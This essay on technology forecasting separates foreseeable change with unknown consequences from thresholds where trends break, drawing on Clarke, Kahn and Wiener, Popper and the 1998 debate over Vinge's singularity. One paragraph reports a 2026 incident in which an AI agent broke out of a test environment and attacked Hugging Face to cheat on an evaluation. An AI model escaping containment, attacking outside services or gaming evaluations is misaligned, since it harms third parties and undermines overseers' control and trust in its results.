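# Telling foreseeable change with unknown consequences from a threshold after which trends break

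## Two kinds of change that forecasters need to tell apart

Much technology forecasting assumes that trends will continue. A trend is a regular pattern in how a measured quantity changes over time, such as the yearly rise in car ownership. Two kinds of change limit what forecasters can predict this way, and discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) often treat them as one.

The car is an example of foreseeable change with unknown consequences, meaning change whose kind people can predict but whose effects they can't. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov remarked in 1953 that it was easy to predict an automobile in 1880 and very hard to predict a traffic problem. *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution* (O'Toole, 2025) traces that remark and a similar one from 1966 by Robert Heinlein, who knew of no writer who had foreseen what the car would do to American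 courtship. The Ladies' Home Journal (1900) did foresee the suburb, which people often add to this list of surprises. Its December 1900 forecasts for the coming century, as selected in Long Now's *100 year old predictions from 1900*, include both automobiles cheaper than horses and Americans living in suburbs. But the magazine did not connect the two, and its suburban commuter pays a penny fare.

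A machine that was good at designing machines would design a somewhat better designer, which would finish the next design sooner, and so on. A forecaster who extended the old rate of improvement would get the rate itself wrong, whether or not they foresaw its side effects. A threshold, or tipping point, is the point past which a process starts to speed itself up in this way, so that earlier trends no longer hold.

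### Two separate questions

The car and the machine raise two different questions: whether the old trend still holds, and whether anyone can foresee the consequences. A yes or no to one can go with a yes or no to the other, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Consequences can be foreseen | Consequences cannot be foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| **Old trend holds** | A savings account at fixed interest | Computers getting steadily faster |
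| **Old trend breaks** | Heart attacks after a smoking ban | Office life after the first Covid-19 lockdowns |

The examples in the top row come from Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, by the computer scientist Ed Felten. An account that pays 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and its owner knows roughly what the money will buy. Computing capacity doubled about every 18 months for roughly fifty years, or 33 doublings, an increase of roughly ten billion times. Someone who extended that trend in 1970 would have predicted computing capacity about right but learned nothing from it about social media.

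The smoking ban broke a trend, but its effect was fairly predictable. Born in Bradford's *Interrupted Time Series presentation notes* (2024), lecture notes from a health research programme in England, describe a case in which acute coronary events fell by 11% after a ban, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 14%. The analysts had chosen a model with a single downward step beforehand because they expected that effect. The lockdowns of 2020 broke the trend in commuting within days, but hardly anyone could have predicted then how full offices would be five years later.

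"Foreseeable but unpredictable" therefore refers to the table's columns, and "past a threshold" refers to its rows. A forecaster can call the effects of AI unpredictable without claiming that its pace will change, or expect the pace to rise without having shown that the results are unknowable. The machine that designs machines belongs in the bottom row, but its column is disputed. The bottom row also includes breaks in trend that are not thresholds. A smoking ban, for example, breaks a trend but does not bring about further bans.

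### Level jump, change of slope and runaway growth

Because trends can break without any threshold, it helps to have names for the ways in which they break. Public health researchers have a standard method for this, interrupted time series analysis, which compares the course of a quantity before and after some event. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, recommend it for measures that began at a clearly defined time. The usual equation, as *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis* sets it out (with other letters), is

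expected value at time t = a + b·t + c·X + d·(t − t\*)·X

where t\* is the date of the event and X is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The starting level is a, and b is the old pace. The number c measures a level jump, a one-off step above or below the trend after which the old pace resumes. The number d measures a change of slope, a lasting rise or fall in the pace. A break can involve one of them or both.

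Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and gains 10 a year, and something happens in year 3. If c = 20 and d = 0, its level jumps. If c = 0 and d = 10, its slope changes.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken trend | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Level jump | 100 | 110 | 120 | 150 | 160 | 170 | 180 |
| Change of slope | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 150 | 170 | 190 |

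In year 5 both broken series are at 170, which is 20 above trend. A forecaster who sees only that figure cannot tell whether the gap will stay at 20 or keep widening, and needs the years on either side to decide. For quantities that grow by a percentage, analysts usually take logarithms first, so that "slope" means the growth rate.

Runaway growth is growth in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, a quantity might start at 100 and reach 200 after 8 years, 400 after 12, 800 after 14 and 1,600 after 15, so that its doublings take 8, 4, 2 and 1 years. The equation above has no term for this, because it allows one break with a straight line on each side, while in runaway growth the growth rate keeps rising. Early runaway growth can easily look like a single change of slope.

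If the doubling times go on halving, they add up to 16 years, and on paper the quantity becomes infinite in year 16. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Growth can also speed up forever without reaching a singularity. If the doubling times are 8, 4, 2⅔ and 2 years (8 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), their sum grows without limit, so the quantity is finite on every date. In an essay, Felten makes the same distinction between growth that outruns every exponential and growth that reaches infinity, and sees no theoretical reason to expect machine intelligence to produce the second kind.

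Felten also wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially over time. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that human population growth had risen from about 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. At those rates, the population doubles in about 70,000, 7,000, 700 and 70 years respectively. That is runaway growth by the definition given here, although Christiano added that it could not go on indefinitely.

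### Why a steep curve is not a threshold

The savings account grows exponentially, which means it gains the same percentage every year and its doubling time is constant. On an ordinary graph, exponential growth looks flat for a long while and then seems to turn sharply upward. The percentage growth is the same before and after this bend, often called the "knee", though people can mistake it for the moment when something changed.

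Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a graph that covers ten years, with a vertical axis running to about 1,000, the line stays close to the bottom until year 6 or 7 and then shoots up. If the graph covers twenty years and the axis runs to about a million, the first ten years look flat, including the earlier surge, and the line seems to take off around year 16 or 17. The second ten years have the same shape as the first graph because every value is 1,024 times the value ten years earlier, and shrinking the vertical scale by 1,024 cancels that increase. The physicist Theodore Modis made this point in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) against forecasters who had dated the knee of technological progress, the point where the curve seems to turn sharply upward. He observed that the apparent knee moves into the future or the past as one stretches or shrinks the vertical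 scale.

The steep part of an exponential curve also tends to fall at the date when someone draws the graph. Kevin Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium) that if Benjamin Franklin had charted the pace of major events in 1800, he would have found the great upturn happening then.

On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height, exponential growth is a straight line however fast it is, so the apparent bend in the curve disappears. A lasting change in the growth rate shows as a kink. Runaway growth shows as a line that keeps curving upward, which is the sign to look for.

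### Where the idea of a threshold came from

Talk of a singularity in human history goes back to one sentence in an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about how technology and ways of living were changing faster and faster, as if humanity were heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. This is Ulam's summary of a private talk, so we can't tell how much of the wording is von Neumann's.

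The phrase is a little odd if von Neumann had runaway growth in mind. In mathematics, a function that just goes to infinity at a point has a "pole" there. Near an essential singularity, a function comes as close as you like to every possible value, however small a region around the point you look at. Taken literally, then, the phrase suggests unpredictability. Two mathematicians would have known the difference, but the phrase may have been loose wording in casual conversation, so I would not conclude much from it.

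Ulam's sentence gives no cause for the break. The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge combined the two ideas in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge placed the threshold at the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, held that it would make the future unknowable, and expected it between 2005 and 2030. He thought that von Neumann had only meant ordinary progress going very fast. Vinge believed that without superhuman minds, such progress would bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which would be a serious upheaval but not a threshold in his sense.

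Later writers have used the word "singularity" for claims about the rows of the table, the columns, or neither. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book made the term popular, gave up the link with infinity when he answered Kelly's essay. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that the metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer has difficulty seeing. This is a claim about what can be foreseen, so objections to the shape of a curve do not apply to it.

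In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon" but that progress was "one smooth curve". He was describing an exponential, and a smooth exponential has no threshold. Yet the same essay says that AI tools are helping to build better AI, and that doing a decade of research in a year or a month would obviously change the rate of progress, which would be a break in the trend.

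By July 2026, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were both saying that we are now in the singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that this came just after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, arguing that the agent had not set its own goals and could not sustain itself. His test is whether an AI is independent of human control, but an AI that fails it completely could still be speeding up the research that produces its successors.

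### What the difference means for planning

When people can foresee a change but not its consequences, the sensible preparation is mostly to build the ability to adapt. Nobody in 1900 could have written good rules for motorway traffic, but later generations could because the problem grew slowly enough for people to watch it, try something and correct their mistakes. Altman relies on this when he writes that people are capable of adapting to almost anything.

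Adapting takes time, though, and past a threshold there is less of it. Suppose a society needs three years to agree on a response and carry it out. If the problem doubles every 8 years, it grows by about 30% in that time. If it follows the runaway series given earlier and people first notice it in year 12, it grows fourfold, from 400 to 1,600. Once a doubling takes less time than a response, the problem is always much larger when the response takes effect than when it was designed, so the measures that matter have to be in place beforehand. Even Altman's essay puts making sure that AI systems reliably act on what people want ahead of spreading the technology widely and letting society adjust.

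Mistaking either case for the other does harm. A government that prepares for a threshold that never comes will have committed itself early to rules based on guesses about harms that nobody could yet describe. If a threshold is near, a government that waits for evidence of harm may get it too late to use it. The hardest case is a threshold with unknown consequences, because governments have to act early without knowing what to do. Vinge thought that people could not prevent the singularity but could set its initial conditions, as small things set off an avalanche. He conceded that with avalanches it may not be clear what the right nudge is.

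## When the kind of change is foreseen but its consequences are not

A forecaster can correctly predict a kind of change without knowing which outcome will happen, because many outcomes fit the same prediction. For example, "cars will become cheap" would be true whether farmers drove them to the railway station or most people drove to work from suburbs.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with the outcomes. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were coming true, and technical expertise made little difference to their accuracy.

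### Where the ignorance comes from

Forecasters often get the date wrong even when they get the invention right. Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer who proposed communications satellites in 1945, wrote a novel two years later that put the first crewed satellites in 1970 and the first Moon landing in 1978. Each happened nine years before the date he gave. Clarke recalled this in *Profiles of the Future*, his 1962 book about the limits of technology, which Arsov (2025) quotes at length in *Quotes*. He dealt with the problem in that book by asking only what would happen, not when. But an invention's consequences depend on when it arrives, because the world it affects will have changed if it comes ten years late.

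The consequences of a technology also depend on how widely it is used. A few thousand cars are a hobby for the rich, while tens of millions need motorways, car parks and a supply of oil. Even the people who make a technology can misjudge how widely it will spread. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites wireless telephony as a success that surprised some of its inventors and promoters.

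Two separate changes can combine to produce something neither would have produced alone. Clarke's best example, also in Arsov's extracts, is the rocket that launched the space age. In 1945 an atomic bomb weighed about five tons, and a rocket able to carry one to another continent would have weighed about 200 tons. The United States largely dropped long-range rockets for almost five years, until lighter bombs were in prospect. Soviet engineers built the 200-ton rocket anyway. By the time they had perfected it, Soviet bombs were lighter too and the army no longer needed such a large rocket, but it could put satellites into orbit. Someone who had forecast bombs and rockets separately would have missed this. Clarke admitted making much the same mistake in his own book, which described perfect communication and effortless travel as if neither would reduce the need for the other.

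People also change their behaviour. *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the papers and discussions of an American commission on the future, includes the oceanographer Roger Revelle's story of a 1935 forecast that the population of the United States would be 165 million in 1990. By 1965 it had already reached 190 million. The forecaster had said that the figure would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, but everyone ignored the condition. Fred Iklé, another member of the commission, pointed out that a forecast can itself change what people do. For example, a warning about a population explosion may lead governments to prevent one.

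The remaining source of ignorance is ideas that nobody has had yet. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. He was right about what telescopes could do, but he did not foresee the spectroscope, which reveals it from a star's light. Clarke thought nobody could blame Comte for this. Better data on telescopes would not have helped him, though better data on birth rates might have helped the forecasters of 1935.

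### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities can be measured, from uncertainty, where they can't. The distinction comes from the American economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). An insurer with records of 100,000 similar houses, of which 200 burn down each year, faces risk. It doesn't know which houses will burn, but it can put the chance of a fire at 0.2% and charge for it. A merchant who gave up horses for cars in 1900 faced uncertainty, because there were too few earlier cases to estimate the odds. Knight used the distinction to explain profit, arguing that if businesses could insure against every bad outcome, competition would leave no profit for those who took the chance.

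Deep uncertainty is worse than the uncertainty in Knight's cases, where people may at least agree about what causes what. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* uses the term when decision-makers don't know, or can't agree, which model of cause and effect to trust or how probable different future events are. For example, a new road will relieve a city's congestion if the number of journeys is fixed, but the congestion may return if faster roads lead people to move further out and drive more. Planners in 1900 could not have chosen between these models by collecting more traffic counts, because the suburbs that would have tested them did not exist. In *Deep Uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel count doubt about a model's structure among the hardest kinds of uncertainty to handle, and cite an earlier view that chance variation is one of an analyst's smaller worries.

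The odds at which a forecaster would bet don't show how much evidence is behind them. One person says 50% because a coin has come up heads in half of 10,000 tosses, and another says 50% because they have no idea. Ten more heads should hardly move the first estimate but could move the second a lot. Many statisticians would still object that no probability is unmeasurable, because a forecaster can always state such odds. But nobody can give separate odds on an outcome they haven't thought of. They can only leave some probability for "something else", which gives a planner little to work with.

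### Popper, MacIntyre and future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some of this ignorance is unavoidable. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against the belief that history follows laws that people can use to predict its course. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. The second premise matters most, and an example illustrates it. If a physicist in 1900 had worked out, with good grounds, what physicists would discover in 1905, the physicist would have known it in 1900, and it would not have been a discovery of 1905.

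Alasdair MacIntyre made the point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because the forecaster has just done so.

Both arguments hold for the content of a new idea, but they do not rule out predicting that an answer will come. When biologists began the Human Genome Project in 1990, they expected to sequence human DNA within fifteen years, and they finished in 2003. Nobody could have written out the sequence in 1990, but to forecast when they would have it, the biologists needed to know only the question, the method and roughly how fast the work would go.

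MacIntyre's story also depends on an invention for which the hardest part is having the idea. In the thirteenth century Roger Bacon wrote of chariots that would move with incredible speed without animals, in a passage that Clarke quoted in a chapter reprinted as *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). Bacon described what a car would do but did not invent the car, because he had no engine. A description of an invention can be full enough to be useful even when nearly all the work of making it remains.

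Popper's conclusion about history is also too broad if it covers every quantity a forecaster might care about. Ignorance of a future discovery can spoil a forecast only if the discovery affects the quantity being forecast. People who extrapolated the trend in computing capacity from 1970 were about right, without knowing how later chips would work. Popper himself accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. He distinguished technological predictions, which describe the steps that would bring about a result, from prophecies, which concern events that people can do nothing to prevent. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about a singularity on the border between the two.

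People can also forecast limits. The conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, including designs that nobody has thought of yet. Others have worked on showing what is possible. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the engineer Eric Drexler's method of working out machines that physical law allows but nobody can build yet. Bostrom also argued that a forecast can be interesting without being specific, as with a claim that all advanced civilisations become more alike. He replied to sceptics that the view that we can know nothing about superintelligence, meaning minds much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, is also a philosophical claim and needs an argument. Popper's argument does not supply one, since it concerns only the content of future discoveries.

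### Clarke's expected and unexpected inventions

In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke tried to sort inventions by whether anyone had foreseen them, using two lists of sixteen entries each. Arsov reproduces the lists from the 1999 edition. The table here divides the list of expected inventions by outcome, which Clarke did not do.

| List | Some of the entries |
|---|---|
| **Unexpected** | X-rays, nuclear energy, radio and TV, photography, sound recording, transistors, carbon dating |
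| **Expected, and since achieved** | Cars, flying machines, steam engines, submarines, spaceships, telephones |
| **Expected, but not achieved** | Immortality, teleportation, telepathy, communication with the dead |

The expected list fits Bacon's case because people had wanted to fly for thousands of years, and the hard part was building the machine. The unexpected list fits MacIntyre's story better. Clarke thought that Archimedes or Leonardo da Vinci would have understood a diesel engine or a helicopter but been baffled by a nuclear reactor.

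The lists are imperfect evidence. Kevin Kelly noted in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions* that Clarke seems to have relied on judgement rather than searching for early mentions of each idea. Some people had evidently predicted nuclear energy, for example. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction cites an 1895 novel in which a mad scientist plans to destroy the Earth with the energy in matter, and Clarke himself wrote that the physicist Ernest Rutherford used to make fun of people who predicted the use of atomic energy. But the fission of uranium surprised almost everyone. Whether an invention counts as expected therefore depends on how much detail the forecast has to include.

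We also can't use the lists to estimate what share of future inventions will be surprises. Everything on the unexpected list already exists, because nobody can list the surprises still to come.

Clarke's lists, however, cover only the inventions, not their effects. Nobody expected X-rays, but once Wilhelm Röntgen announced them, their main use was fairly obvious, and within weeks doctors were using them to look at broken bones. People did expect the car, but its effects were not obvious.

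Consequences can be partly foreseeable, even when a forecaster gets the cause or the size wrong. In an essay for the magazine Horizon, Clarke (1962) predicted that communications satellites would bring cheap calls to anywhere, instant mail without postmen, library books on home screens, the end of the printed newspaper and a decline in travel. The predictions about calls and mail came true, although undersea cables rather than satellites carry most of the traffic. Printed newspapers have declined but survive, and people travel far more than they did in 1962.

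### Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute tried to do this systematically for the year 2000. Their paper in *Toward the Year 2000* begins with thirteen long-term trends in Western society, such as urbanisation and the accumulation of scientific knowledge. They then looked for turning points in the periods 1900–1933 and 1933–1966, and projected population, output and other quantities forward. The result was a "surprise-free" projection, the future that would seem less surprising than any other specific one. They assumed the trends would continue and left out wars, revolutions, depressions and other major upsets.

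Extending current tendencies gave a world population of 7.2 billion in 2000, but Kahn and Wiener allowed for other things they knew and projected 6.4 billion. They wrote that it would be very surprising if 33 years passed without many political and technological surprises, and offered the projection as a standard for comparison.

| Subject | Kahn and Wiener on the year 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
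| World population | 6.4 billion | About 6.1 billion |
| US population | 320 million | About 281 million |
| US output, in 1965 dollars | $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion, probably near the top | About $2,300 billion |
| Soviet Union | A wealthy state of 350 million people | Broke up in 1991 |
| Chinese growth of 10% a year | Left out as a surprise | Close to 10% a year from 1980 to 2000 |

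The forecasters did best on world population, which changes slowly because most people alive in one decade are still alive in the next, and worst where a political decision could change the course of a whole country. They had listed China's growth as a possible surprise but set it aside.

They also listed 100 technical innovations they thought almost certain by 2000. The technology forecaster Richard Albright later asked eight experts to score each one from 1, for a remarkable success, to 5, for a forecast that made no sense. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that about 45% were rated accurate, meaning an average score of 2 or better. Satellite broadcasts to homes and the wide business use of computers scored among the best, while human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives scored among the worst.

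In the book version of their work, Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90–95% of such forecasts. Muehlhauser checked what they meant against their second list, of 25 less likely innovations. They called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If all 100 items on the main list were likelier than that, at least 83 should have come true on average. Muehlhauser concluded that Kahn and Wiener had been hugely overconfident, though some of the forecasts were too vague to score well.

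The errors varied by field. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, and attributed this to steady trends in the underlying technology. But the economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, had already observed that electronics was the one area where change had been faster than a forecaster in 1966 would have expected. He thought that in materials, transport and medicines, projecting the historic pace would have led people to expect far more than they got. The two findings are compatible because Kahn and Wiener correctly listed home computers that communicate with the outside world, but the list entry did not include how many there would be or what people would do with them.

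A correct forecast may contain very little. For example, Kahn and Wiener listed the increasing generation of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere among various changes to the environment. They were right about the increase, but their paper does not discuss a warmer climate.

### Wild cards and scenario sets

A wild card is an event that planners think unlikely but that would have large effects. They list such events beside their main projection and ask what each would change, what its early signs would be and whether any cheap preparation would help. Kahn and Wiener's list of excluded surprises could have served this purpose. A company that had asked in 1967 what it would do if China grew by 10% a year would have had an answer ready, even if it thought such growth improbable. But a list can include only events that somebody has thought of, so it doesn't help planners prepare for ideas that nobody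 has had yet.

Scenario sets describe several complete futures instead of adding single events to one future. Kahn and Wiener wrote eight "canonical variations" on their standard world: two in which countries cooperated more, three in which they turned inward and three in which there was more disorder. They wanted to see how trends might fit together, and warned that the real future would probably mix several themes. All eight variations stayed fairly close to the surprise-free projection, so they differed less than their number suggests.

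Planners who consider several possible futures must choose a policy without knowing how likely each one is. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, suggest that planners ask which actions today would serve long-term interests across many futures, rather than what the long-term future will bring. One way is to compare each choice's regret in each future, meaning how much worse it turns out than the best choice for that future.

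Suppose a town needs a bridge. A narrow one costs £10 million, but congestion will cost another £20 million if traffic doubles and £60 million if it quadruples. A wide bridge costs £40 million and avoids congestion. A narrow bridge with foundations for later widening costs £14 million, plus £28 million if the town widens it before traffic quadruples.

| Total cost, with regret in brackets (£ million) | Traffic stays flat | Traffic doubles | Traffic quadruples |
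|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bridge | 10 (0) | 30 (0) | 70 (30) |
| Wide bridge | 40 (30) | 40 (10) | 40 (0) |
| Narrow bridge that can be widened | 14 (4) | 34 (4) | 42 (2) |

The bridge that can be widened is never the cheapest, but it is never more than £4 million worse than the best choice, while either of the others could be £30 million worse. The town can see this without deciding how likely each future is, but the result still depends on which futures the planners include. If they had left out the one in which traffic quadruples, the narrow bridge would have looked best.

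These methods are more useful than a single dated forecast when the consequences are unclear. According to The New York Review of Books, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, writing in 1965 for the same commission as Kahn and Wiener, thought major fighting in Vietnam would most likely peter out about 1967 in a substantial American victory. A plan that depended on that forecast would have failed within two years.

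### Why surprise is not evidence of a threshold

A technology can have unpredictable effects without breaking all earlier trends, though commentators sometimes treat such effects as a sign that it will. Forecasters missed some effects of cars, satellites and computers, and none of these surprises required a process that drove its own acceleration. Kahn and Wiener looked back at what people might have projected in 1900 and in 1933, and concluded that most of the major events of the following 33 years would have surprised them both times.

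An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a new technology will lead to a threshold. Suppose also that every technology that leads to a threshold has important effects that nobody foresaw, and so do 95% of major technologies that don't lead to one. Learning that the new technology will have such effects should then raise the estimate from 10% to about 10.5%. To raise it much further, the forecaster would need to observe something that is rare without a threshold, such as doubling times that keep getting shorter.

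## Whether anything can be predicted beyond a threshold

People might still be able to predict some of what happens after a threshold, even though earlier trends no longer help. Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that such prediction would be impossible once minds greater than ours drive progress. Thirteen people commented on his idea in 1998, many of them critically. In his replies, he separated the part of the claim he could defend from the part that rested on intuition.

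### Vinge's argument of 1993

Vinge listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvements to the brain. He was more confident that such intelligence would arise because any one of these would be enough.

Vinge then argued that animals adapt to problems and sometimes invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works, because a species has to try out each solution in the real world. People can try out solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected greater minds to run such simulations much faster still and to use them, among other things, to create even greater minds. He thought the resulting era would be as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

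Vinge concluded that people would have to discard the models they use for forecasting, because those models come from a world in which humans are the cleverest agents. He thought science fiction writers had noticed the problem first. They had once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations soon led to something unknowable, which he described as "an opaque wall across the future".

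Most of the case for such a wall depends on what Vinge called "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind, rather than "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind running faster. Speed alone would not create the wall. A mind running a million times faster than ours would fit a year of thought into about 32 seconds. Nobody could keep up with it, but it would still think in ways that people recognise. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life.

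The weak point in the argument is the inference that the arrival of new minds would leave us knowing nothing about what follows. Some of our models depend on human limits, but others, such as the laws of motion, do not. Vinge himself made predictions about the world beyond the threshold, including that superhuman minds running it would have plenty of uses for machines of roughly human ability.

### Bostrom's three claims

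The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. Anyone could then join two weeks of debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped technology would free humans from their biological limits.

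Nick Bostrom's comment separated three claims that people were making under the name "singularity". Verticality is the claim that technological progress will become extremely fast, Superintelligence that people will create minds greater than their own, and Unpredictability that nobody can know what the world will be like afterwards. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two proved true but the results were predictable, we should say that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature. In his reply, Vinge called Verticality a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence, which suggests that he considered the new minds the essential part.

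Superintelligence could arrive without any acceleration, on a date that anyone could work out from the trend. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a case in which machine intelligence grows by the same amount every year while human intelligence stays constant. If machines start at 10 on some scale and gain 2 a year, and people are at 100, the machines draw level in year 45 and then pull ahead.

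Bostrom doubted Unpredictability most. He pointed out that it is a very strong claim, because it means that we lack knowledge of the later world now and also that we cannot get it. If it were true, nobody would have any reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could anticipate how today's actions would affect the world after it.

Steering requires much less than a full forecast. If careful design raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 60%, everyone would have a reason to be careful, even though nobody could say which outcome would happen. Complete unpredictability would rule out even that comparison. Bostrom's argument is therefore awkward for Vinge, who wanted people to set the singularity's initial conditions. It does not prove that complete unpredictability is false, because an inconvenient claim can still be true. Someone who accepted total ignorance could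 still try to delay the threshold because they disliked gambling on a complete unknown, but they would have no basis for choosing between ways of crossing it.

### Wall, horizon or fog

Anders Sandberg, who also took part, had sorted the meanings of "singularity" differently, into three versions that the writer Damien Broderick described in his own comment. In a transcension, people turn into something completely different. An inflexion point is the moment when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. A prediction horizon is the point beyond which an observer can no longer forecast usefully.

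These meanings have very different implications for forecasters. Sandberg's 2009 paper represents the inflexion point with the equation

X′ = r(K − X)X

where X is what people know, X′ is how fast it grows, K is everything there is to know and r sets the pace. Knowledge grows fastest when X is half of K. After that, change slows down and forecasting should become easier. Transcension has the opposite effect on discussion, and Sandberg thought it the most dangerous of the three meanings for that reason. People who adopt it tend to answer every question by saying that nobody can predict anything about the later world, which ends the inquiry in the same way as saying that something is the will of God.

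Alexander Chislenko, another of the commentators, noted that every prediction is an observer's estimate of chosen quantities for a certain time ahead. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because different people reach it at different points and it keeps moving. He wrote that few people have ever tried to understand how modern civilisation is changing, so for most people the singularity has already arrived.

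Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed the same idea on the email list. Michael Lorrey, one of the participants, argued that people will see further as technology makes them more intelligent, so the singularity will always be in the future. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it as a horizon. But he expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and he doubted that someone who went through it would still be the same person. He thought it would be odd to describe a child as an embryo with a wider horizon. Lorrey's argument also doesn't apply to people who don't become more intelligent.

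Hanson expected our vision of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities", as it does already, rather than stop at a wall. Vinge had compared humans trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people can think abstractly and have languages that can state almost anything. Theories of logic and computation distinguish sharply between such general systems and narrow ones, and people are already general. Groups of people also manage systems that no single member understands. Hanson granted that the best new minds might require new concepts, but saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to us.

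However, people who could follow an explanation might still be unable to forecast in time. A mind a million times faster than ours would do about 114 years of thinking in an hour, and a person might understand every step yet need more than a century to go through it. Hanson's argument is a reason to doubt that events beyond the threshold would stay a mystery forever, but it doesn't show that forecasters could work them out beforehand.

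The programmer Hal Finney thought that much simpler creatures could predict something about superior ones. Butterflies do not understand people, but their instincts make them avoid large animals, which often saves them from collectors. Lice and cockroaches live successfully with us. Finney suggested that we might likewise predict the few aspects of posthuman behaviour that matter most to us. But he chose species whose instincts happen to work around humans, unlike those of the dodo, which was not afraid of sailors and died out.

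### What Vinge defended

In his reply, Vinge remarked that people usually doubted whether machines could ever match human minds, but this group objected most often to the claim of unknowability. He reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence could plausibly arise if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this mild form of his position "still very credible".

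He also explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. He had never meant that anything would become infinite.

Vinge was less sure of the strong claim of unknowability. Hanson had argued that any creature with a human level of thought could understand higher levels, at least in a general way, and Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this. His intuition still favored the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed view like Hanson's had seemed increasingly plausible to him. For example, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with vast unconscious abilities underneath. Such a creature would be a lot like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge said he would keep speculating about superhumans because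 it was fun, and because in a slow transition people's lives would depend on it.

The mild claim is easy to accept, since progress has become harder to understand before. A clockmaker of 1700 could have taken apart most machines of the time and seen how they worked, but would have learned very little from opening a microchip. People still made useful forecasts about computers. A forecaster who accepts the mild claim should allow for a wider range of outcomes. Only the strong claim would be a reason to stop forecasting, and Vinge supported it with intuition rather than proof.

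In *Singularity*, a message to the email list, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and focused the dispute on timing. Hanson thought most people would agree that the world of our descendants in a billion years is very hard to imagine, but Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

Much of the disagreement about foresight is then about pace. Suppose forecasters can see about two doublings ahead. If a doubling takes 15 years, they can see 30 years ahead, but if it takes a month, they can see only two months ahead. They understand the process equally well in both cases, but in the second they have hardly any time to use that understanding.

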